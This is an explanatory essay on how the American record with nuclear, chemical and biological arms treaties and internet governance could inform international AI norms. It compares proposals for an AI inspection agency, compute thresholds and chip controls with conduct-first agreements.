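# Building international norms for AI: what the American experience with nonproliferation and internet governance offers

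## Four regimes and the American part in them

International norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how states and companies should develop, sell and use AI systems. Diplomats and researchers who want to build them often look to older technologies for precedents, especially nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the internet. The United States had a large part in all four. It helped write the weapons treaties, and its Defense Department funded research that led to the internet. American companies also make many of the most capable AI models today, so how the US government has usually acted in those four fields is relevant to what norms it might accept for AI.

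The comparison gained wide attention in spring 2023, when OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would deal with "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses human ability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many analysts instead expected a "regime complex", meaning overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, none with authority over the others.

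### Terms

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982), defined international regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decisionmaking procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of policy. A regime in this sense is not a government. The nuclear nonproliferation regime, which exists to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or groups, includes a treaty, an inspectorate, groups of exporters and many habits. Krasner also sorted scholars by how much they thought regimes mattered. Some held that power and interest determine what states do and that regimes change little. Others saw regimes as a basic part of international life, and a middle group thought they matter only under certain conditions. Someone who takes the first view will expect an AI agreement to last about as long as the strongest states find it convenient.

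*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) defines a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", which has become the standard definition. One government cannot create a norm by announcing it. American officials condemned commercial cyber espionage, in which states hack foreign companies to benefit their own firms, but on Finnemore's account a norm against it began to take shape only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. Norms also differ from principles because they tie particular actors to particular conduct. "Information ought to be free" may be a principle, but it gives nobody in particular a duty. This specificity makes norms harder for governments to agree on but more useful once they exist, because others can hold a named actor to account.

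A norm need not be law, and writing one into law does not guarantee that anyone believes in it. Finnemore gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which signed the UN convention on discrimination against women. A political commitment falls between law and mere expectation. It is a public undertaking between states that has no legal force. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but not to make a political commitment, so political commitments are quicker to conclude and easier for the next president to drop. The 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial cyber espionage was a political commitment.

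Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. A United Nations paper divides it into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and judging compliance. It treats the process as political as well as technical. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says verification aims to detect violations, deter them and build confidence among the parties.

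Verification is hardest for dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and chemistry is the clearest example. The chemical weapons treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, partly by how much commercial use they have. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research organisation, describes Schedule 3 chemicals as ones that industry generally makes in large quantities and that have some potential as weapons. One is phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The rules on declaration and inspection are strictest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3, which limits the burden on industry for the chemicals it uses most.

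The last term, multi-stakeholder governance, means rule-making in which companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. It suits technologies that states do not control. Finnemore points out that, unlike with nuclear weapons, governments have no monopoly on making or using cyber technology.

### The four regimes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It divides its members into two classes, listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain count as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise to pursue disarmament and, in the IAEA's summary, not to help any other member acquire nuclear weapons. All other members give up nuclear weapons, and in exchange the treaty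 recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Article III of the treaty (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) requires the non-nuclear members to conclude agreements with the IAEA, individually or jointly. Under these agreements the agency applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency was founded in 1957, before the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements as models for AI, describes how little the agency can do alone. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a suspected violator to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force.

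The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and the last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed outcome. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the latest failure largely to one paragraph, in which the American delegation insisted on stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The treaty remains in force, since its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and delegates still expressed general support for it. But the conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

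The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires every member, without exception, to destroy whatever chemical weapons it holds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, oversees the work. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, all of which has been destroyed, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States finished destroying its declared stock in July 2023. However, the total covers only what states chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons and withheld information about its stocks and factories, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports.

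The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the oldest ban on an entire category of weapons and has the thinnest institutions. No international organisation implements it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background document for a UN conference (2025), and the unit itself has four staff positions. Members exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misjudgement. No more than 113 members have sent a report in any year. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the convention. Yet biological weapons never became widespread, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit. A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the convention, and the group's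 last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

No treaty of this kind governs the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, writes technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily. The UN convenes an annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which debates policy but does not decide it. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American approach as one of limited government and deference to private technology companies, for the sake of free speech and innovation. The European Union has wanted more regulation, and China has wanted full state control. Those differences have turned leadership elections at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, into contests over who should set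 the rules.

| Regime | In force | What it forbids | Who checks | Who takes part | Role of private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1970 | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five members; helping others to acquire them | IAEA, through accounting and inspections | 191 states, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Nuclear operators keep records and admit inspectors; they have no vote |
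| CWC | 1997 | Developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons | OPCW, through declarations and inspections | 193 states | Chemical makers report on listed substances and host inspections |
| BWC | 1975 | Developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons | No inspectorate; members consult each other or ask the Security Council to investigate | 189 states | No direct role; national laws apply the ban to them |
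| Internet bodies | No treaty; IETF from 1986, ICANN from 1998, IGF from 2006 | No general prohibition; they set technical standards and contract terms | No inspectorate; equipment that ignores the standards may fail to connect | Engineers, firms, civil society groups and governments | Full participants, and often the leading ones |

### Recurring American moves

Six moves recur in the American record, though no single administration planned them as a method.

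- Settle a text with the main rival first. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts of the NPT before the disarmament committee in Geneva.
- Take a unilateral step. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stock, before any treaty required it.
- Trade access for restraint. President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 offered other countries the peaceful uses of nuclear energy under an international agency, which became the IAEA.
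- Control supplies. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Washington brought the main exporters together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club whose members agree on what not to sell, and to whom.
- Enlist industry. The trade association of American chemical manufacturers advised negotiators on the CWC's inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention.
- Keep exceptions for itself. The 1998 law that put the CWC into effect in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

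These moves did not always go together. The NPT came with a joint Soviet-American draft, an offer of access and a permanent exception for the five nuclear powers, and the suppliers' club followed some years later. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and a text agreed with Moscow led to a treaty without inspectors. Washington mostly left internet governance to engineers and firms, though it supervised ICANN under a government contract until 2016. Four regimes are too few to show which moves mattered most, particularly since other forces also played a part, such as the fear of nuclear war and the commercial appeal of a single network.

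Some of the moves also conflict with each other. Export controls limit the access to nuclear technology that the NPT offers countries that renounce the bomb. The same dispute continues over biology. CBW Events reports that at the August 2026 talks, exporting countries wanted to keep making their own decisions on transfers, while importing countries wanted a way to counter refusals.

The United States has at times blocked or left efforts it helped start. In the 1990s, BWC members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States had rejected a proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still expresses regret that the negotiations failed. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus at the NPT review conference over a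 proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That year it also joined five other powers in a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive IAEA monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The Trump administration withdrew in 2018, arguing that the limits were too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran at first kept to the terms, according to IAEA reports, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

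The United States has often supported checking compliance while being reluctant to accept a legal duty to undergo it, and this pattern has continued. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records that in 2025 American diplomats invited other countries to join a US-led initiative to use AI in monitoring and enforcing the BWC. In August 2026, at the working group in Geneva, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification.

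People who apply this record to AI hold five broad positions. Some want a treaty with inspectors. Others want states to agree on responsible conduct first and leave treaties for later. A third group would govern AI much as the internet is governed, with firms and engineers taking part in decisions. A fourth favors control by the countries that supply the key technology, together with their allies, and a fifth wants a universal regime under the United Nations. They disagree about whether AI is too unlike weapons for the lessons to apply, whether anyone could check compliance, whether norms hold without inspection, and whether rivals would join.

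## The case for a treaty with inspectors

A government may believe that very capable AI is dangerous and still hesitate to restrain its own companies because it cannot see what foreign ones are doing. If inspectors could show that every country was keeping to the same limits, each would have less reason to race. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article, argues that arms control for AI needs such checks as much as nuclear disarmament does. The IAEA and the OPCW are the main evidence that governments will admit foreign inspectors and keep admitting them for decades.

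Supporters also argue that AI is easier to inspect than it looks. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power of specialised chips, even though anyone can copy the finished model's file. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both depend on an input that few companies can make. By Belfield's count, each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Belfield expected that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),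 a Washington think tank, also treats the control of uranium and plutonium as a template. The comparison depends on compute remaining the bottleneck, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training across many scattered sites, would weaken the case considerably.

### What the proposals would forbid

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority to supervise, rather than ban, projects above a set level of capability or compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, and restrict deployment. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and national governments could then impose them. The founders doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence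 altogether, writing that even "something like a global surveillance regime", which the attempt would require, might fail.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, check compliance and help countries gain access to AI, much as the IAEA helps them with nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency leverage, because the agreement's members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The agreement would copy Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear states that lack safeguards. Each generation of chips soon outclasses the last, so a country could not simply stockpile chips and then break the rules. Under Belfield's plan, the agency would grow out of joint testing by national AI safety institutes and would add data centre inspections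 last. Its members would probably be American allies and not China, although China could later regain access to chips by accepting checks.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, considers inspectors as part of a different plan. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had suggested that countries move superintelligence research into one highly secure international laboratory, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a similar idea. Such a laboratory makes sense only if nobody runs a rival project, so governments would need a way to find unauthorised ones. Wasil would also give an agency a role in emergencies, since the IAEA already runs a centre that shares information and arranges help after nuclear accidents.

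The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text with the United States and China at its head. It would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, and let people keep using existing models. The limits refer to floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps by which engineers measure a training run:

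- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI used about twenty times that much for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

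The draft would ban some research as well as some training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that had once needed 81 times as much compute, and the limit on training would no longer be effective. The ban therefore covers research on more efficient algorithms and chips, and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as unavoidable.

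| Proposal | What it would forbid | What the agency could do | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large projects that fail safety standards | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | An international authority with unspecified members |
| Belfield | Selling large numbers of advanced chips to countries that do not comply | Set standards, monitor firms and data centres, share benefits | Probably the United States and its allies |
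| Wasil | Advanced AI research outside a joint laboratory | Detect and report unauthorised projects | Member governments, with much depending on the great powers |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that would make the limits useless | Approve training runs, track chips, inspect sites, order pauses | The United States and China, each with a veto |

These differences matter more than the shared label. OpenAI and Belfield propose an agency that would let companies keep building stronger models under supervision, which is closer to what the IAEA does for nuclear power. MIRI's agency would exist mainly to stop companies from building such models.

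Some governments now support part of the idea. On 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before companies release frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed. The United States and China, on which MIRI's draft depends, did not, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Two months later, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI could be verified and independently audited.

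### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards rest on the exchange of promises in the NPT, and for many countries the main attraction is technical help with peaceful uses of nuclear science, such as radiotherapy and power plants. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a London organisation that funds work on nuclear risks, said of most IAEA members, "They're in it for the carrots." He was less sure that an AI agency could offer anything comparable, since companies already sell AI almost everywhere. Belfield suggests offering access to chips, which are scarce.

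After joining, a non-nuclear state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material. It also gives the agency the design of every facility that will hold any. Operators then keep accounts for each part of a plant, much as a warehouse does, and periodically stop to measure what is actually there. The central calculation is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

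The difference between the plutonium in an operator's books and the amount measured is rarely exactly zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They count and weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and compare what they find with the books. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

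To decide how large a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics think these figures are too high, because the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

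Detection also has to come early enough for other governments to react, so the agency set timeliness goals that roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium inside spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to visit a stock of separated plutonium far more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

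If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the director general takes it to the agency's board. The board can demand access or explanations, and it can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

MIRI's draft applies the same reasoning about quantity and time to chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the illegal level of 10²⁴. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would therefore have a long time to notice someone training a model on an undeclared cluster just below the limit. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. As in nuclear accounting, the register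 would do little to catch someone who never registered.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed how serious that weakness could be. It had joined the NPT, accepted safeguards and passed its regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA inspectors had checked only the material that Iraq declared, which left out the secret programme, and Iraq had not diverted enough of the declared material to raise an alarm.

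In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to states' safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it reports on more than its stocks of nuclear material, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places where they have reason to look for undeclared work, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and test the dust for particles left by enrichment, which are very hard to clean away. Inspectors thus went from checking that all the declared material was there to also checking that the declaration was complete. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states had brought one into force by 2025.

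Supporters of an AI agency often cite this history as a reason to begin modestly. Belfield notes that the first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the standard inspection agreement followed only in the early 1970s. Robichaud told CyberScoop that the nuclear systems "started off really weak and have gotten better over time". They did improve, but forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol, and the main reform came after a war happened to expose a failure. An AI agency that started weak might need to improve much faster.

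Taiwan's nuclear safeguards offer another precedent for AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. It is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their proposed AI agreement, so that China and Taiwan would not have to settle Taiwan's status first.

### Chemical inspections and private companies

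Private AI companies have more in common with chemical manufacturers than with most nuclear operators. Chemical manufacturers are numerous, compete with each other and protect trade secrets, and many of their ordinary products could also help someone make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to bring such companies under inspection without ruining them, so some advocates consider it the closer model for AI.

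The convention sets different rules for its three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts. Companies must declare a plant once the amount it handles in a year passes a threshold, which ranges from one kilogram to one tonne depending on the chemical. The plant becomes open to inspection at ten times that threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, companies must declare a plant above 30 tonnes a year, and it becomes open to inspection above 200 tonnes.

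Companies submit declarations to a national authority, which sends them to the OPCW. Its inspectors then make routine visits to a selection of plants to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. A Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice of a visit, which normally lasts no more than a day. Most companies handling small quantities never see an inspector. The compute thresholds in the AI proposals are similarly meant to exempt small developers.

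The convention allows any member that suspects another of cheating to request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers abusive, which, as Wasil and colleagues explain, takes a three-quarters majority. Otherwise, the suspected state may not refuse the inspection.

Managed access protects secrets during an inspection. The inspected state can cover equipment, switch off computer screens, remove sensitive papers and let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they pick at random. It can also limit chemical analysis to showing whether a listed substance is present. In return, it must make a reasonable effort to convince the inspectors by other means that it is not hiding anything illegal. A comparable rule for AI might let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without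 reading a company's code.

Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. In their draft, the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus. Because the council would at first consist of only the United States and China, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments run their own checks and by protecting whistleblowers, but its formal inspection power is still weakest against the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues chose the veto because they thought neither country would join without a decisive voice.

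American chemical companies supported the CWC for practical reasons. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and few of them had any business in the chemicals it banned outright. Their trade association had helped negotiators test the inspection rules, so the companies knew roughly what to expect. The convention also restricted trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. American exporters would have faced those restrictions if the Senate had rejected the convention, and the association put the possible loss at $600 million a year. Drug companies, by contrast, opposed inspections under the BWC. Belfield recalls that they lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

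Whether AI companies would behave like the chemical makers probably depends on the proposal. An agency that certified developers as safe and gave them access to markets would benefit companies, as the CWC did. MIRI's agreement would forbid the product on which frontier developers have staked their future, whereas nerve gas was never an important part of the chemical industry's sales.

The Senate approved the CWC in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. The 1998 implementing law repeated this rule and gave the president the right to refuse inspections, although the convention allows no refusal. The sample rule protects companies from foreign laboratories that might learn their recipes, but it also requires other members to trust analysis done in the United States. An AI treaty would probably face the same demands, particularly over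 military data centres. MIRI's draft already allows lighter monitoring for sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this as unfair.

### Detection and enforcement

A treaty with inspectors can fail because the inspectors miss a violation, or because they find one and no effective response follows. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a global "pause button" for large training runs. They warn that rules without enforcement get ignored, and that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. Known violations of the nuclear and chemical treaties have involved both failures, but enforcement has been the more persistent problem.

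North Korea is the clearest case. It joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Within months of the inspectors' first visits, tests of their samples indicated that it had done so several times. The United States supplied satellite pictures of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with Washington froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear device in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had found the discrepancy in its declaration.

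IAEA inspectors at first missed secret nuclear work in Iran, which the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed serious violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that helped bring about the 2015 deal. For a few years detection and enforcement worked together. But in 2018 the United States, which had done the most to enforce the limits, withdrew from the deal. Wasil takes this as a warning that any agreement is vulnerable to political change in a major power.

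Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, but inspectors still measured the stock. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, American aircraft bombed the main enrichment sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, and they could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That is about ten significant quantities, each equal to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 42 kilograms of uranium at that enrichment. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

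Inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium until the bombing began and lost track of it afterwards. This suggests that inspection worked for detection, though the case can also be read as a failure because years of inspection did not prevent a crisis or a war. The loss also shows that force can destroy the information on which later enforcement would depend.

Exiles revealed Iran's nuclear programme, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the NPT protects informants from government retaliation. Their draft treaty would void secrecy contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections seem well suited to AI, because a secret project would need skilled staff, some of whom might be frightened of what they were building.

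Syria joined the CWC in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in its declaration. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. They could do little more, because Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally. The OPCW gained proper access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited inspectors to sites that he had never declared.

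Russia itself is a harder test, since it holds that veto. The United States sanctioned Russia in 2024 after concluding that Russian soldiers had attacked Ukrainian troops with chemical weapons. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an election. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW opened no official inspection and described the evidence then before it as "insufficiently substantiated". Later that year an OPCW team found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front, but the team had no mandate to say who had used it. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia, but governments have been unwilling to use this power against each other. As of 2025, no member had ever requested such an inspection anywhere.

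These cases are a biased sample because violations attract more attention than compliance. Most members of both treaties appear to keep their promises, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test. Nobody can say how much of that record is due to inspectors, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one. Still, the failures suggest that better instruments alone would not make an AI treaty work. In North Korea and Syria, governments had enough evidence to act but could not agree on strong measures in time.

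The AI proposals try to avoid that deadlock in different ways. Belfield would have chip-exporting countries stop selling, which requires no Security Council vote. This would hurt most countries but do less against one that makes its own chips. Scher and colleagues go much further. As a last resort, if sanctions and diplomacy failed, their draft would let a member sabotage an illegal AI project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. They would rule out annexation and regime change. The threat might be credible against a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent.

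### Whether great powers would submit

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) raise the most serious historical objection in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. IAEA inspections have mainly constrained regional powers, and great powers could give up chemical weapons partly because they had other ways to deter an enemy. If governments come to regard advanced AI as decisive and irreplaceable, the Chemical Weapons Convention may be a poor guide to how they will behave. Inspection is harder still where AI overlaps with cyber weapons, which, unlike missiles, lose most of their value once a rival has seen them.

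The strongest counterexample on inspection is START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how each side permanently stationed inspectors at some of the other's missile facilities, where they could check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The two countries carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. So great powers have accepted very intrusive checks from their main rival. But START I limited the number of weapons both countries already had, and left them free to keep thousands and design new ones. Its successor, New START, also depended on political relations. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

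MIRI's draft would require more than START I did, because it would stop two rivals from developing a technology that both consider vital. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as concern grows. They warn against waiting too long, since more chips and better algorithms would make the limits harder to check.

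Wasil sets a lower standard for success. Compliance with international agreements rises and falls, and an AI treaty does not need to last forever. Under the plan for a joint laboratory, the treaty would only have to hold until the lab's researchers had learned to build and control very advanced AI safely. Wasil suggests the researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending largely on relations between the great powers.

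## The case for agreed conduct before treaties

A treaty with inspectors has to define what it forbids, and the countries that matter most have to accept it. Some analysts and governments would start with an agreement on how states should behave with AI, which they consider easier. A treaty might follow once governments were used to the rules, or it might prove unnecessary.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI is too widely spread for governments to lock it down, but that "even when technologies cannot be contained, state behaviors can nonetheless be constrained". They rely on three precedents:

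- The 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial cyber espionage dealt only with conduct, since neither the United States nor China could stop the other from building tools for cyberattacks. Officials settled the text within weeks. Klyman and Piliero want a similar joint statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion abroad.
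- The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restrained how closely American and Soviet warships could manoeuvre around each other. Because it said nothing about what kinds of ships either side could build, new technology did not make it obsolete. It also required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, and states could give similar warnings of AI accidents or of the start of large training runs.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets states build rockets and satellites but forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It also makes governments answer for what their companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers.

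The agreement on naval incidents and the space treaty are both legally binding, so Klyman and Piliero's argument is mainly about whether to regulate conduct or possession, and it allows for binding law. Governments that want norms first usually mean voluntary commitments, which are weaker.

Several governments defended agreeing on conduct before negotiating treaties at a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Singapore's delegate accepted that many people see binding rules on autonomous weapons as the gold standard, but argued that a premature treaty would not meet that standard because it would hardly work without the states that build such weapons. Japan wanted more discussion to develop a common understanding. India wanted states to compare how they were applying the principles they had already agreed.

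Rules about conduct may also spare negotiators the task of defining a forbidden technology, which can take years. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how they were still arguing over single words in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal". Most states feared that this would leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, partly to keep guided missiles out, while most others thought the word "identify" made the description too narrow. Each government had an interest in how many weapons the description would cover.

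### How norms form

The hope that voluntary conduct will become something lasting draws on a theory by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. Their article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages.

A norm begins when a few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. Henry Dunant did this after seeing wounded soldiers left to die at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention.

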